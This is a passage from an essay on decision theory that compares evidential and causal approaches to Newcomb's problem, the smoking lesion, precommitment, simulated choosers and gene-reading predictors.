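Yudkowsky concedes that four friends are a small sample, but their answers illustrate that a person can take one box in Newcomb's problem without following EDT, which would have led them to choose chocolate in the soda problem. Nozick proposed in 1993 that people weigh evidential and causal value together, so that the million in Newcomb's problem outweighs the thousand. That doesn't explain the friends' answers, because the stakes are the same in the soda problem and the million should have outweighed the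 thousand there too. The three one-boxers gave the answers that both EDT and CDT recommend committing to in advance, though the anecdote doesn't show that they reasoned that way.

### The tickle defense

Yudkowsky hid the soda's effect from introspection to rule out the tickle defense. If a subject could feel a craving for chocolate, she could choose vanilla under EDT.

The philosopher Ellery Eells gave the defense a general form. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets it out for a gene that causes both smoking and cancer. Let G be the presence of the gene, A the act of smoking, S the cancer, and T a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires. Eells assumes that the gene can influence a rational agent's choice only through her beliefs and desires. Once T is given, the gene makes no further difference to whether she smokes:

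P(A | T & G) = P(A | T & not-G)

Independence works in both directions, so once T is given, smoking makes no difference to the probability of the gene either. In this story the gene is the only link between smoking and cancer, and therefore

P(S | T & A) = P(S | T)

Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose half the population has the lesion. Among people with the lesion, 90% feel a strong urge to smoke, compared with 10% of people without it. People with the urge smoke 80% of the time and people without the urge smoke 20% of the time, whether or not they have the lesion.

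| What the agent knows about herself | Chance of the lesion if she smokes | Chance of the lesion if she refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about her urges | 74% | 26% |
| She has the urge | 90% | 90% |
| She doesn't have the urge | 10% | 10% |

If she knows nothing about her urges, EDT favors refraining by 469,400. Once she knows whether she has the urge, EDT favors smoking by 1,000 either way. It then also agrees with CDT that committing to refrain would lose her 1,000.

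The defense depends on two assumptions, as Schwarz (2021) points out in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, notes on a book by the philosopher Arif Ahmed. The agent must believe that the gene works through desire, and she must know her own desires. Bas van Fraassen, another philosopher, suggested a case that violates the first assumption, in which the gene affects whether an intention to smoke leads to actual smoking. Ahmed answers that she really chooses whether to *try* to smoke, and that trying is no evidence of the gene. Schwarz accepts this answer but doubts the second assumption. EDT tells an agent to choose the best act given her beliefs and desires, and she could do that reliably without being able to say what they are. Even an agent who feels an urge to smoke may not know enough, because if everybody has some urge and the gene only strengthens it, she needs to know how hers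 compares with other people's.

Ahmed suggests that she could learn about her desire by deliberating, because as she makes up her mind to smoke, she becomes confident that she will, and this confidence is evidence about her desire. Schwarz replies that by the time she is certain, she has already decided, and until then smoking is still bad news.

To show that the defense can fail, Schwarz describes a gene that causes both cancer and a desire to smoke so strong that carriers would rather smoke and get cancer than avoid both. The agent doesn't have the gene but doesn't know that. She would mildly enjoy smoking and very much wants to avoid cancer. Refraining is excellent news for her, since carriers always smoke, so under EDT she should refrain. An agreement not to smoke would be equally good news, because no carrier would willingly sign one. But signing would deprive her of a small pleasure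 without reducing her risk of cancer.

Brian Skyrms found another difficulty, which Huttegger (2023) examines in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*. Suppose an agent's act becomes less informative only as she becomes surer what she will do. In the lesion problem, an undecided agent would start leaning toward refraining. As she grew surer, the difference between her chance of having the lesion if she smokes and her chance if she refrains would shrink. Once it reached about a tenth of a percentage point, smoking and refraining would look equally good, and she would stop there, almost certain to refrain. Skyrms's own example was Newcomb's problem, where the evidential deliberator can get stuck close to taking one box.

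Huttegger avoids this by letting the gap shrink as deliberation goes on, whichever way the agent is leaning. The agent then ends up taking both boxes, and by the same reasoning she would smoke. This may be a fair picture of an agent who can learn everything relevant by thinking. It doesn't cover one who believes that hidden factors influence her choice, as in the soda problem, where the hidden desire is part of the description. Huttegger doesn't claim that EDT and CDT always agree.

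Neal suspects that the tickle defense is "too clever" and wonders whether people who approve of smoking in this story are simply reasoning causally and adding the defense afterward. *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?* argues that the defense changes the problem by replacing a gene that makes people choose gum with one that gives them an urge to choose it. Both objections seem fair, but it is more natural to suppose that the gene works through a felt urge, and in that case the defense succeeds. It is much weaker when the agent can't observe the influence on her choice, such as when a gene affects her reasoning but not her desires.

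### Committing to both

A natural objection is that a person can commit not to smoke just as she can commit to taking only one box. If willpower or a contract can make her take one box, it can also keep her from smoking. And if she might later find smoking irresistible, she might find the extra $1,000 irresistible too.

The difference between the problems doesn't depend on how hard it is to keep a commitment. Suppose someone can keep either commitment perfectly. Her early commitment to take one box influences whether the million is there. Committing not to smoke keeps her from smoking, but her risk of cancer stays the same because smoking has no influence on the lesion or the cancer.

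The objection is stronger when the agent first hears of the boxes after the examination. The predisposition the predictor examined is then as fixed as the lesion, so Gibbard and Harper's comparison holds. Yudkowsky's claim that the two problems differ in structure depends on the agent having a chance to act before the examination.

Another forum post, *preferences:decision theory :: data:code*, agrees that the problems differ but denies that the usefulness of precommitment is the fundamental reason. That seems right, at least for a causal decision theorist. Precommitment is useful to her in Newcomb's problem because it lets her influence the common cause, and any other way of influencing it would work as well.

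The closest medical counterpart to committing early to one box would be an operation to remove the lesion before it could cause cancer. The smoking lesion problem rules this out by stipulation, but suppose a surgeon could do it. A causal decision theorist with even odds of having the lesion would pay up to 490,000 for the operation, because it would raise her chance of escaping cancer from 0.5 to 0.99, and she could go on smoking afterward.

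## Changing after the predictor has looked

Suppose the predictor scans the agent on Monday, before she has heard of the boxes. On Tuesday someone explains the problem to her and offers to rewrite her decision procedure so that she will take only box B. On Friday she makes her choice. Monday's scan was thorough enough for the predictor to predict with 99% accuracy whether she would accept Tuesday's offer. If it predicted that she would, it put the million in box B.

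She is in what Burgess calls the second stage, when nothing she does can influence the contents of the box. Even so, about ninety-nine of every hundred people who accept the offer find the million on Friday, compared with about one of every hundred who decline and then take both boxes.

### The offer on Tuesday

A causal decision theorist makes the same comparison on Tuesday that she will make in front of the boxes. If p is her probability that box B is full and c is the price of the rewriting, then

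U(accept) = p × 1,000,000 − c

U(decline) = p × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Accepting does not affect Monday's scan, so p is the same in both lines, and accepting leaves her $1,000 + c worse off whatever p is. The condition for a worthwhile commitment, Δz > x + c, fails because Δ is now zero.

Under EDT, V(accept) is 990,000 − c. V(decline) is 990,000, because an evidential decision theorist will take only box B even if she declines. As before the examination, she gains nothing by paying.

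She has a reason to pay only if she doubts that she will take just one box. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that she will take both boxes on Friday, and that the predictor would have foreseen this. V(decline) falls to 0.9 × 990,000 + 0.1 × 11,000 = 892,100. Under EDT she should then pay up to $97,900 for the rewriting, even though it cannot change what is in the box.

Calling a late change "pointless" could mean that it has no effect on the box's contents, that it leaves the agent worse off, or that she would have acted the same way without it.

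| Who changes, and when | Effect on box B | Effect on what she takes | Cost to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal decision theorist, before the examination | Makes the million likely | One box instead of two | $1,000 + c |
| Causal decision theorist, after the examination | None | One box instead of two | $1,000 + c |
| Evidential decision theorist, before or after | None | None | c |

A late change costs the causal decision theorist $1,000 because it makes her leave behind money she would otherwise take. An agreement not to smoke is bad for her in the same way. An evidential decision theorist who trusts herself would leave the money anyway, so the change is redundant and she can lose only the fee.

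### "The predictor knows I will change"

The link between changing and finding the million suggests an argument for accepting Tuesday's offer anyway:

1. The predictor has already worked out whether she will change, and is right 99% of the time.
2. So if she changes, box B very probably contains the million, and if she doesn't, it is very probably empty.
3. She would much rather find the million and leave the $1,000 than get only the $1,000.
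4. She should choose the act that gives her the best prospects on the supposition that she does it.
5. Therefore she should change.

A causal decision theorist accepts the first three steps but rejects the fourth, which summarizes EDT. She thinks the better prospects give her a reason to be pleased if she learns that she will change, but not a reason to change.

The argument is more tempting when the second step is instead that if she *were* to change, the predictor *would have* foreseen it and filled the box. Causal decision theorists accept choosing the act that would lead to the best outcome, so they must now reject the second step. Suppose Monday's scan showed that she would decline, and the predictor left box B empty. If she accepted on Tuesday, the scan result would still have been the same. The predictor would have made a rare mistake, and she would get nothing. A 99% record means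 that people seldom surprise the predictor, which doesn't imply that the box would have been full if she had.

The argument is of little use even to someone who accepts it, because its fourth step supports taking one box on Friday just as strongly as it supports changing on Tuesday. Anyone who will still accept that step on Friday doesn't need to change. The argument therefore gives a reason to change only to someone who accepts it on Tuesday but expects not to accept it by Friday.

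She could try to arrange the change in advance. Suppose she learns of the whole setup on Sunday and plans to accept the offer on Tuesday. If the plan is sure to hold, Monday's scan will detect it and she will find the million, but then the plan is itself an early commitment. If she is free to reconsider on Tuesday, she will notice that the scan is over and cancel, and a good predictor will foresee this. The plan works only if it will take effect on Tuesday without her further consent.

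Neal cites Wolfgang Spohn, who holds that thinking about the question after the examination only reveals a view the chooser already had. Neal objects that people can reconsider a view and come to a quite different one, which seems right. But even on Spohn's account, the causal decision theorist gains nothing by accepting the offer on Tuesday, because accepting would reveal the view she held on Monday without changing it.

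### A prediction made before birth

The time between the examination and the agent's choice depends on the predictor. Neal mentions a proposal to build one from brain recordings that reveal a decision 350 to 400 milliseconds before the person is aware of it, but denies that this would be a version of Newcomb's problem, because it leaves the chooser no time to think. For someone who wants to commit, though, such a predictor would be ideal, because she could put off committing until the last half-second before she chooses.

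At the other extreme, Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2009) describes a predictor who predicts the agent's choice before she is born. As in the case of the demon who read the agent's DNA at birth, even an agent who can bind herself perfectly is too late to affect the prediction, so a causal decision theorist takes both boxes and gets only $1,000.

Meacham uses the case against a defense that Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne suggested for decision theories. If a theory leads to bad results only for agents who cannot bind themselves, they argued, the fault lies in that inability and not in the theory. In Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist who can bind herself in time gets the million. But when the prediction predates her, being able to bind herself doesn't help, so this defense of CDT fails.

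If both boxes are transparent, an evidential decision theorist can have reason to commit herself even long after the predictor has acted. Once she sees what is in box B, her choice is no longer evidence about it, so EDT tells her to take both boxes. A good predictor will foresee this and usually leave box B empty. Meacham points out that she will therefore bind herself to taking only box B before she looks. With a 99% accurate predictor, her expected payoff under EDT is $979,000 higher if she does so. A causal decision theorist would refuse to be bound after the predictor has acted, even for free.

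The commitment CDT recommends therefore depends on when she can commit. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer note that if the predictor relies on her genes, one could imagine her choosing those genes before her birth. CDT would then favor genes that lead to one-boxing.

### Deciding early and deciding late

Two people face the same predictor. In the week before the examination, the first pays $500 to bind herself to taking one box. The second makes no commitment, thinks the problem over in front of the boxes, and takes only one. If the predictor foresees both choices equally well, the first averages $989,500 and the second $990,000.

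Yudkowsky calls a problem time-invariant if an agent who performs a given act at a given time gets the same outcome no matter when she decided on it. Newcomb's problem appears to be time-invariant, because the predictor is supposed to be good at predicting what people will do whether or not they have committed in advance. If so, the early committer's $500 bought nothing. Yudkowsky suggests that paying to decide early in a time-invariant problem is a sign of dynamic inconsistency, in which an agent's plans and later choices conflict even though nothing that affects the outcome has changed.

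The classic example of someone who binds himself in advance is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew his preferences would change and he would want to steer toward the Sirens. A causal decision theorist can deny that she is like Ulysses, because her preferences stay the same. Both before and after the examination, she prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000 and $1,000 to nothing. She commits in order to influence someone else, which Yudkowsky illustrates with a game from the philosopher Edward McClennen. Row moves first and Column second, and each cell gives Row's payoff followed by Column's.

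| | Column cooperates | Column exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Row trusts Column | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Row plays safe | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Exploiting gives Column one point more in either row. Row can see this and plays safe, so both get 2. If Column could give up 0.2 points to make exploiting impossible, and Row knew, Row would trust Column, who would end up with 2.8. Column's preferences stay the same throughout. A private resolution would have been enough for Ulysses if he could have kept it, but Column has to let Row know about the commitment. The causal decision theorist is in Column's position, except that her opponent can detect a private resolution.

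She can then answer the argument from time-invariance by pointing out that her early commitment *caused* the predictor to put the million in the box. The late one-boxer also found a million, but nothing she did on Friday had caused it to be there, and she left $1,000 behind.

Yudkowsky replies that we make decisions for the sake of their outcomes. In Newcomb's Soda, an evidential decision theorist can say that the same choice provides different evidence at different times. If that excuse fails because the payoffs are the same, the excuse that the same choice has different effects at different times should fail too. Yudkowsky acknowledges that this argument assumes a purely outcome-based standard, and doesn't take it further at that point.

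The averages are correct if the predictor is equally good with both kinds of one-boxer. However, the claim that the fee buys nothing relies on comparing the early committer with a different person. A causal decision theorist who keeps her $500 will take both boxes on Friday and average $11,000, so paying the fee leaves her $978,500 better off on average. The late one-boxer's case shows only that someone who will take one box anyway shouldn't pay for help doing so, and a causal decision theorist can agree with that.

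The averages also don't settle what someone should do if she first hears about the boxes after the examination. Late one-boxers are rich because they were already people who would take one box when they were examined. An evidential decision theorist will tell her to take one box on Friday, because if she does, she was very probably such a person all along. A causal decision theorist will say that this just repeats the fourth step of the earlier argument.

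### Not knowing whether the predictor has looked

Someone who hears about the boxes may not know whether the examination has happened. Let r now be her probability that it is still to come. If it is, changing her decision procedure raises the chance that box B is full by Δ. If it is over, the change has no effect on the box. She gives up x and pays c in both cases, so a causal decision theorist should change when

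r × Δ × z > x + c

With the standard figures and no fee, the change is worth making if r exceeds 1,000/980,000, or about 0.00102. With a $100,000 fee, r must exceed about 0.103. If r is 0.5, a free change is worth 0.5 × 980,000 − 1,000 = $489,000. She should therefore usually change unless she is almost certain she is too late.

The same product applies to the policy-maker in Sjölander's comparison, who wants to know which decision theory to teach. If the predictor has yet to examine a share r of the population, teaching people to take one box has an average effect of r × Δ on the prediction. This raises average winnings when r × Δ exceeds x/z, or 0.001.

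If there is an even chance that the examination is over, finding out first would save her $1,000 half the time, so the information is worth $500. But the predictor may look while she waits. If finding out takes an hour, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance that the examination takes place during that hour is less than about one in 2,000. She would do better still with a change that took effect only if the examination was yet to come, and a causal agent designing its own successor would look for something like that.

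*The Meta-Newcomb Problem* (Bostrom 2001) describes a case in which, unlike those so far, her probability that she is in time depends on what she expects to do. Predictor has either already filled box B or left it empty in the usual way, or will wait to see which boxes she takes and then put in the million only if she leaves box A. Each happens about half the time. If that were all she knew, there would be an even chance that her choice determines what goes in, so CDT would recommend taking only box B, with an advantage of $499,000.

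But there is also a Metapredictor, with an excellent record of predicting both Predictor and the chooser. Metapredictor tells her that either she will take both boxes and Predictor will move afterward, or she will take only box B and Predictor has already moved.

An evidential decision theorist takes only box B and expects the million. A causal decision theorist has trouble settling on a choice. If she expects to take both boxes, she should think that Predictor is still waiting, which is a reason to take only box B. If she expects to take only box B, she should think that Predictor has already moved, which is a reason to take both. Suppose she sets her probability that Predictor is waiting equal to her probability of taking both boxes, and keeps adjusting. The two reasons balance when both probabilities are 0.001. She would then be 99.9% sure of taking only box B, though under causal decision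 theory she would have no reason to prefer it.

### When the chooser may be a simulation

A predictor might work by simulating the agent in detail as she decides in front of simulated boxes. If the simulated agent's thoughts are just like the real one's, someone deliberating in front of the boxes can't tell whether she is real or simulated. If she is the simulation, the predictor hasn't finished looking, because it is examining her choice.

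This undermines the dominance argument for two-boxing. If she is real, taking one box costs her $1,000. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box. Let s be her probability of being the simulation. Then

U(one-box) − U(two-box) = s × 1,000,000 − (1 − s) × 1,000

and CDT recommends one-boxing when s is greater than 1 in 1,001. Neal puts s at one half, which gives one-boxing an advantage of $499,500.

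The calculation assumes that she wants the real chooser to get the money even if she is the simulation. If she cares only about her own fate, the simulation has nothing at stake, because the predictor will presumably shut it down whatever it chooses. She should then decide as if she were real, and CDT again recommends taking both boxes. Neal finds this indifference bizarre, since she is never sure that she isn't the real chooser, and the real chooser's thoughts are nearly identical to hers. Neal adds that people change from minute to minute, so if she cared about no one even slightly different from herself, she wouldn't care about her own future self either. She could answer that she will turn into her future self, whereas the simulation will never turn into the real chooser. But most people who imagine themselves in this situation would probably want at least one of the two to leave with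 the million.

If s is high enough, CDT also no longer gives her a reason to refuse Tuesday's offer, but she doesn't need the offer because she will take one box on Friday anyway. The offer would be useful again if the predictor simulated only her response on Tuesday and inferred the rest. She might then be the simulation on Tuesday, but on Friday she would know that she was real and would want both boxes. Under CDT, she should therefore accept the rewriting while she is still unsure whether she is real.

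### How far the simulation argument extends

Cooper and colleagues ask whether the approach works beyond the convenient case of a single accurate simulation. In one of their examples, the predictor fills the box with probability 0.75 if the agent takes one box and 0.25 if she takes both. This predictor might toss a coin, simulate her if it lands tails, and fill the box at random if it lands heads.

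Her probability of being the simulation then depends on the answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a person wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and can't remember any earlier awakening. "Halfers" hold that waking gives her no evidence about the coin, so the probability of tails stays at one half and her chance of being the simulation is one in four. "Thirders" give tails more weight because it produces more awakenings, which makes the chance one in three. Both figures are far above 1 in 1,001, so CDT recommends one-boxing on either view.

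To generalize this, Cooper and colleagues let the agent randomize, so that her policy is a probability for each act. They call a policy ex ante optimal if it has the highest expected value given that she has it. This is an evidential standard, and it favors one-boxing even if the predictor used her genes. CDT permits a policy, in their sense, if an agent who expects to follow it sees no act that would do better. They ask whether CDT could permit the ex ante optimal policy if the agent had suitable beliefs about where she might be, such as in front of the real boxes or inside the predictor's simulation.

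They prove that such beliefs exist whenever the predictor's behavior varies smoothly with the agent's policy (that is, the function connecting them is differentiable). In some cases, a finite number of simulated choices reproduces the predictor's behavior exactly. In others, simulations reproduce only its response to small changes in her policy, which is enough. They also give a version that doesn't use simulations, in which the agent's probability of being at some point in the story depends on how often that point is likely to occur and how strongly what happens there responds to her policy.

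Neal works through a case that fits this result. The predictor runs three simulations and goes with the majority, and the agent can randomize. From an outside view, her best policy is to take one box with probability 0.99983, which earns eight cents more on average than always taking one box. The agent reaches the same probability by causal reasoning, given a three in four chance that she is a simulation. Her choice affects the prediction only if she is a simulation and the other two disagree. At that probability, the expected gain from tipping the majority offsets the expected loss from giving up $1,000.

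But CDT can permit other policies too. In Neal's case, suppose she is certain that she and all her copies will take both boxes. Her own choice can't change the majority, so taking one box would only risk $1,000. CDT therefore also permits always taking both boxes, which earns just $1,000. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, a variant of the prisoner's dilemma, the permitted policies include both the best and the worst available. Their theorem shows that a causal decision theorist with the right beliefs *can* settle on the best policy, but she needs something besides CDT to select it.

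They also prove that the approach can fail if the predictor's behavior can jump abruptly as her policy changes, as it does when the predictor always bets on the likelier of her two acts. When such jumps are allowed, there is at least one problem in which no reasonable set of beliefs makes CDT permit the best policy. By "reasonable" they mean that she gives some probability to being any exact copy of herself that might exist, takes her choice to influence what that copy does, and gives no probability to situations that can't arise.

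The proofs show that suitable beliefs exist, but not that she ought to hold them. Cooper and colleagues suggest that she may have reason to hold them even without a literal simulation, because perhaps she should treat anything that will do exactly what she does as a copy of herself. This has some appeal when the predictor follows her reasoning step by step, but much less when it only knows her occupation. A person deciding whether to smoke would also find it hard to believe that she might be a lesion. Other theories recommend one-boxing without requiring her to doubt where she is, by treating her choice as settling both the act and the prediction.

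### Statistical predictors and simulating ones

Neal argues that the right choice depends on how the predictor works. An ordinary statistical predictor sorts people into categories, perhaps by education or blood pressure, and looks up how often earlier participants in each category took one box. It doesn't simulate the agent, so she can't be a simulation and should take both boxes.

To show why, Neal describes an impersonal version of the problem in which the predictor makes the same prediction for everyone. It surveys a sample of the population and fills every opaque box if most people would take one box, and none if most would take both. Participants know that 80% of people would make the same choice, but not which choice. A participant who considers herself typical, and starts out thinking the two possibilities equally likely, should take her own choice as evidence about the majority.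 The probability that the opaque boxes are full is 0.8 if she takes one box and 0.2 if she takes both. Under EDT, the expected value is therefore 800,000 for one-boxing and 201,000 for two-boxing.

Everybody's opaque box has the same contents, so within any given population, those who take both boxes always leave with $1,000 more than those who take one, even though one-boxers expect to be rich and two-boxers expect to be poor. Committing early wouldn't help either, unless the participant was in the sample and her answer tipped the majority.

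Neal thinks the same reasoning holds when a statistical predictor makes a separate prediction for each person, though it is harder to see. In one example, the predictor is right 80% of the time in a town settled by Norwegians and Italians. A resident's choice might be linked to the prediction through her religion, the books she has read, her relatives or her bowling scores. Neal argues that whatever the details are, she would see that she should take both boxes if she knew them, so she should take both even without knowing them.

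Arif Ahmed, whom Neal quotes, rejects this kind of argument. He argues that her choice is evidence about what is in the box before she learns the details but not afterward, so she faces two different problems and may reasonably answer them differently. Assuming that the difference doesn't matter would amount to assuming that EDT is wrong. Ahmed is right that the argument won't convince a committed evidential decision theorist. The impersonal version is a stronger challenge to EDT, because the participants who follow EDT's advice are visibly poorer than their neighbors who don't.

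Neal believes that a predictor with near-perfect accuracy, such as 99.99%, would have to simulate each participant's thoughts. A choice may depend on whether a particular memory comes to mind or a pencil breaks mid-calculation, and no list of categories would capture that. If the simulation is conscious, CDT recommends one-boxing for the reasons already given. Many people feel most strongly that they should take one box when the predictor is almost never wrong. Neal says they are right, but that this doesn't support EDT over CDT, since CDT agrees with them.

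This depends on functionalism, the view that anything which works the way a mind does is a mind, whatever it is made of. If a simulation could reproduce a person's choices without being conscious, she could be sure she wasn't a simulation, and Neal would treat its predictions like those of a statistical predictor. A predictor also probably doesn't always need a simulation to be highly accurate. Someone who made a firm commitment years ago and has told all her friends about it is easy to predict without one.

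Neal assumes that the chooser knows which kind of predictor she faces and sets aside cases where she only suspects a simulation. Those cases matter to someone who hears about the boxes too late to commit, because a slight suspicion is enough to change what CDT recommends. If she thinks there is a one in a hundred chance that the predictor ran a conscious simulation of her, and she is a halfer about Sleeping Beauty, her probability of being the simulation is 0.005. That is about five times the probability CDT requires for one-boxing, provided she cares what the real chooser wins.

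## Cases between a predictor and a gene

In 1969 Nozick favored taking both boxes but doubted that the argument for it would convince anyone who preferred taking one. He thought that in some cases of inherited disease, a person should clearly choose the dominant act, however strongly that act is correlated with the disease. So he asked one-boxers why it is right to follow dominance in those cases but wrong to follow it with the boxes.

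Schmidtz and Wright (2008) retell one of these cases in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*. Joe knows that his father is either Stu or Tom. Stu died of an inheritable disease genetically linked to a tendency toward academic life, and Tom did not. Joe would rather be an academic than an athlete, but he reasons that if he goes into athletics, he is less likely to be Stu's son, and so less likely to get the disease. Nozick thought it would be wild to choose a career on that basis. He admitted that the example was imperfect, because Joe should already be able to learn as much from his preference for academic life as from his choice. A better example would need a tendency that shows up only in people's decisions.

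Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, held that Newcomb's problem and the medical cases have the same structure, in which a common cause influences both the act and the payoff. *Does Evidential Decision Theory really fail Solomon's Problem?* recounts a non-medical case in which King Solomon wants to sleep with another man's wife. Uncharismatic leaders often do this and often lose their thrones, while charismatic leaders rarely do either, but the affair itself would not cause a revolt. A forum discussion, *Newcomb-like problem*, adds that people who buy computers are less likely to die of malaria, because wealth accounts for both.

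New information also affects both cases in the same way. A participant in that discussion points out that a genetic test for the lesion would end the resemblance to Newcomb's problem, since smoking would then give no further evidence about whether the smoker has the lesion. Similarly, after a look inside box B, one-boxing would give no further evidence about what the box contains.

Nozick noticed one possible difference. An explanation of why box B is empty has to mention the agent's act, because the predictor had a belief about that act. Joe can inherit a disease without anyone having a belief about his career. But a belief about an act can rest on almost anything. Cassandra, for example, had a belief about what the philosophy student would do, and the student could not have changed it by committing herself.

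A more promising difference is that changing an agent's decision procedure can change a prediction but not a gene. Two questions help test this on harder cases. First, if someone else changed the agent's procedure because a coin landed heads, early enough for any predictor to notice, would that alter her chance of the good outcome? Second, if she freely chose the change, would her choice be evidence about the outcome? A causal decision theorist will pay to become a one-boxer only if the answer to the first question is yes. Under EDT, a yes to the second question alone can be enough.

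### A predictor who reads one gene

The forum post *Two-boxing, smoking and chewing gum in Medical Newcomb problems* replaces the predictor's usual scan with a DNA test. Most people who take both boxes have a "two-boxing gene", and one-boxers don't. The predictor, Omega, puts the million in box B if and only if the person lacks this gene. The writer, Caspar42, expected most of the forum's readers to take one box, and could not see how the problem differed from the one about chewing gum and throat abscesses, where the usual view is that one should chew.

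In a looser version, suppose half the population has the gene, and 90% of carriers and 10% of non-carriers take both boxes. One-boxers then find the million 90% of the time and two-boxers 10% of the time. Under EDT, one-boxing is worth 900,000 and two-boxing 101,000, the same values as the two flavors of ice cream in Newcomb's Soda.

If a coin decides who becomes a one-boxer, half the people whose coins land heads lack the gene, as in any random group, so they average $500,000. If the coin had made them two-boxers instead, they would have averaged $501,000. Omega is a predictor by any ordinary standard, and is right 90% of the time about people who choose for themselves. But committing to one box doesn't influence Omega, just as committing not to smoke doesn't prevent cancer in the smoking lesion.

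One reader illustrated this with the photic sneeze reflex, an inherited tendency to sneeze in bright light. Omega checks whether the agent has the gene for the reflex and, if so, gives her $1,000,000. Omega then makes her stare at a bright light and pays her $1,000 if she doesn't sneeze. She should stifle the sneeze if she can. She may be delighted to feel it coming, since it suggests she has the gene, but sneezing won't earn her the million.

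The same reader also imagined that the players are AI programs whose source code contains a variable called TMP3. Programs in which TMP3 is true tend to take one box, and Omega looks only at that variable when deciding whether to fill box B. Rewriting the code that chooses between one box and two would not affect whether Omega fills box B. Switching TMP3 from false to true would get the program the million, even if it then took both boxes. The useful change is therefore to the variable, just as the student's best plan was to leave graduate school.

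A commenter called Unknowns argued that the genetic version is identical to the original, because reading a program's source code to see whether it will one-box is the same as reading a person's genetic code for the one-boxing gene. This is true in front of the boxes, where the agent can change neither the code nor the gene, but not a week earlier. An Omega who reads the whole program will find any change made then to the part that decides, while an Omega who reads only TMP3 will miss it.

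Another reader thought the answer depends on how Omega came to use that gene. If Omega picked a gene at random and it happened to correlate with two-boxing, the same number of boxes will be full whatever people choose. If Omega instead surveys the population and uses whichever gene is most common among two-boxers, people's choices help determine which gene it reads. One person switching to one-boxing would hardly ever change the gene Omega uses, but converting a large group that shares a gene might. An official deciding what to teach everybody could therefore have a reason to promote one-boxing, even though no single pupil has a reason to pay for the lesson.

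### A gene that shapes reasoning

Unlike a sneeze, the two-boxing gene may be hard to separate from a person's reasoning. Caspar42 pointed out that it might work by making people comfortable with causal decision theory. Someone who finds the causal argument persuasive, or who decides to stay a causal decision theorist, would then have reason to suspect that she carries the gene.

Suppose a university offers a course that reliably turns students into one-boxers. Half the population has the gene. Because the gene makes CDT attractive, only 20% of carriers sign up, compared with 80% of noncarriers. Everyone who doesn't sign up takes both boxes.

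| How people come to take the course | Average for those who take it | Average for those who don't |
|---|---|---|
| They choose for themselves | $800,000 | $201,000 |
| The university holds a lottery | $500,000 | $501,000 |

EDT values the course at $599,000 for a typical person who doesn't know whether she has the gene and will take both boxes unless she enrolls, while CDT values it at −$1,000. The course teaches volunteers and lottery winners the same thing, and the volunteers are richer only because of traits they had before enrolling.

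Critics of one-boxing in this problem sometimes argue that acting on the correlation would destroy it. One reader objected that if she thought she could make a good world more likely by doing what people in that world tend to do, she would do it in either world. Unknowns replied that the correlation would survive, because the gene leads some people to reason this way and others not to. Both could be right, about different populations. If an essay in favor of one-boxing persuaded carriers as easily as noncarriers, its converts would find the million only half the time, but if it mostly persuaded noncarriers, being persuaded would be evidence that the million was there. Caspar42 stipulated that the correlation persists among people who know about the study, so one-boxing remains evidence of the million but has no causal effect on whether it is there.

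In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) considers a daughter who might have a gene that causes cancer, and hopes that she would adopt EDT. A reader replied that once she has been born with or without the gene, her decision theory makes no difference to whether she gets cancer. The two remarks are compatible if the gene affects which theory people adopt. Her adopting EDT could then be evidence that she lacks the gene, but teaching her EDT would not reduce her risk of cancer.

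Some readers objected to the idea of a gene that settles a decision. One argued that if a person's genes determine what she does, she isn't deciding at all, and it is pointless to ask what she should do. Others answered that her brain also determines what she does, and that a chess program still has to look ahead even though it is deterministic. The second view seems right. Determinism can't be what separates the gene case from the predictor case, because a predictor can be just as reliable as a gene and may rely on the same facts about her brain.

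The forum post *Counterfactuals* suggests that the two problems differ in how tightly the decision is connected to its cause. One can imagine the hormones released by a lesion never reaching the brain, so that a person with the lesion decides as if she didn't have it. It is harder to imagine her deciding differently with exactly the same brain. This may explain why the smoking case feels more open than Newcomb's problem, but tightness can't be the whole difference. Suppose the two-boxing gene produces two-boxing in all but one case in ten thousand. A free choice to take one box is then almost conclusive evidence that the million is there, but people made to take one box by a coin toss still find it only half the time.

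### Nationality and past behavior

MacAskill notes that a predictor can do better than chance without knowing anything about how the agent thinks. For example, if Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, a predictor who fills box B for every Scot and leaves it empty for everyone English will be right more often than not.

An Englishwoman who learns that the prediction is based on where people come from should take both boxes. If a coin toss made her a one-boxer, she would still be English and would get nothing. Her own choice to become a one-boxer isn't even good evidence that the million is there, because she already knows she is English, and no English one-boxer finds the million. Several readers made this point in reply to MacAskill, and one of them noted that EDT seems to agree.

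Her choice would be evidence again if she didn't know her nationality. Suppose she grew up abroad with adoptive parents and thinks she is equally likely to be Scottish or English. If 60% of Scots take one box and 60% of the English take both, then under EDT one-boxing is worth 600,000 and two-boxing 401,000. She is now in Joe's position, treating her own choice as a clue to her parentage. Knowing her nationality would change the value of that evidence, but a commitment would be useless either way.

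In another of MacAskill's examples, the predictor goes by how she has acted before. She can change that record while she is still making it, unlike her nationality. Suppose the predictor watches ten practice games with $10 in the clear box, and fills box B in the real game if she took only box B every time. If she changed her procedure before the practice games, she would get the million but give up $100 in practice and $1,000 in the real game.

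But she wouldn't need to change her procedure. Each practice choice affects the real prediction, so CDT already tells her to take one box all ten times. It then tells her to take both boxes in the real game, and she leaves with $1,001,000. A predictor who only counts past choices can't distinguish a patient causal decision theorist from a sincere one-boxer. Becoming a sincere one-boxer is worthwhile only if the predictor can tell the difference.

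MacAskill also imagines a predictor who paints the transparent box green, knowing that green is the agent's favorite color and that she will struggle to leave a green box behind. If the predictor does this only when box B is empty, the prediction will often be right because the predictor helped make it true. Training herself to resist green would make the predictor wrong more often, but it would not put any money in box B.

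### A lesion that tracks the decision

Several of the predictors discussed so far work like genes, but commenters on another forum post, *Smoking lesion as a counterexample to CDT*, argued that a lesion can work like a predictor.

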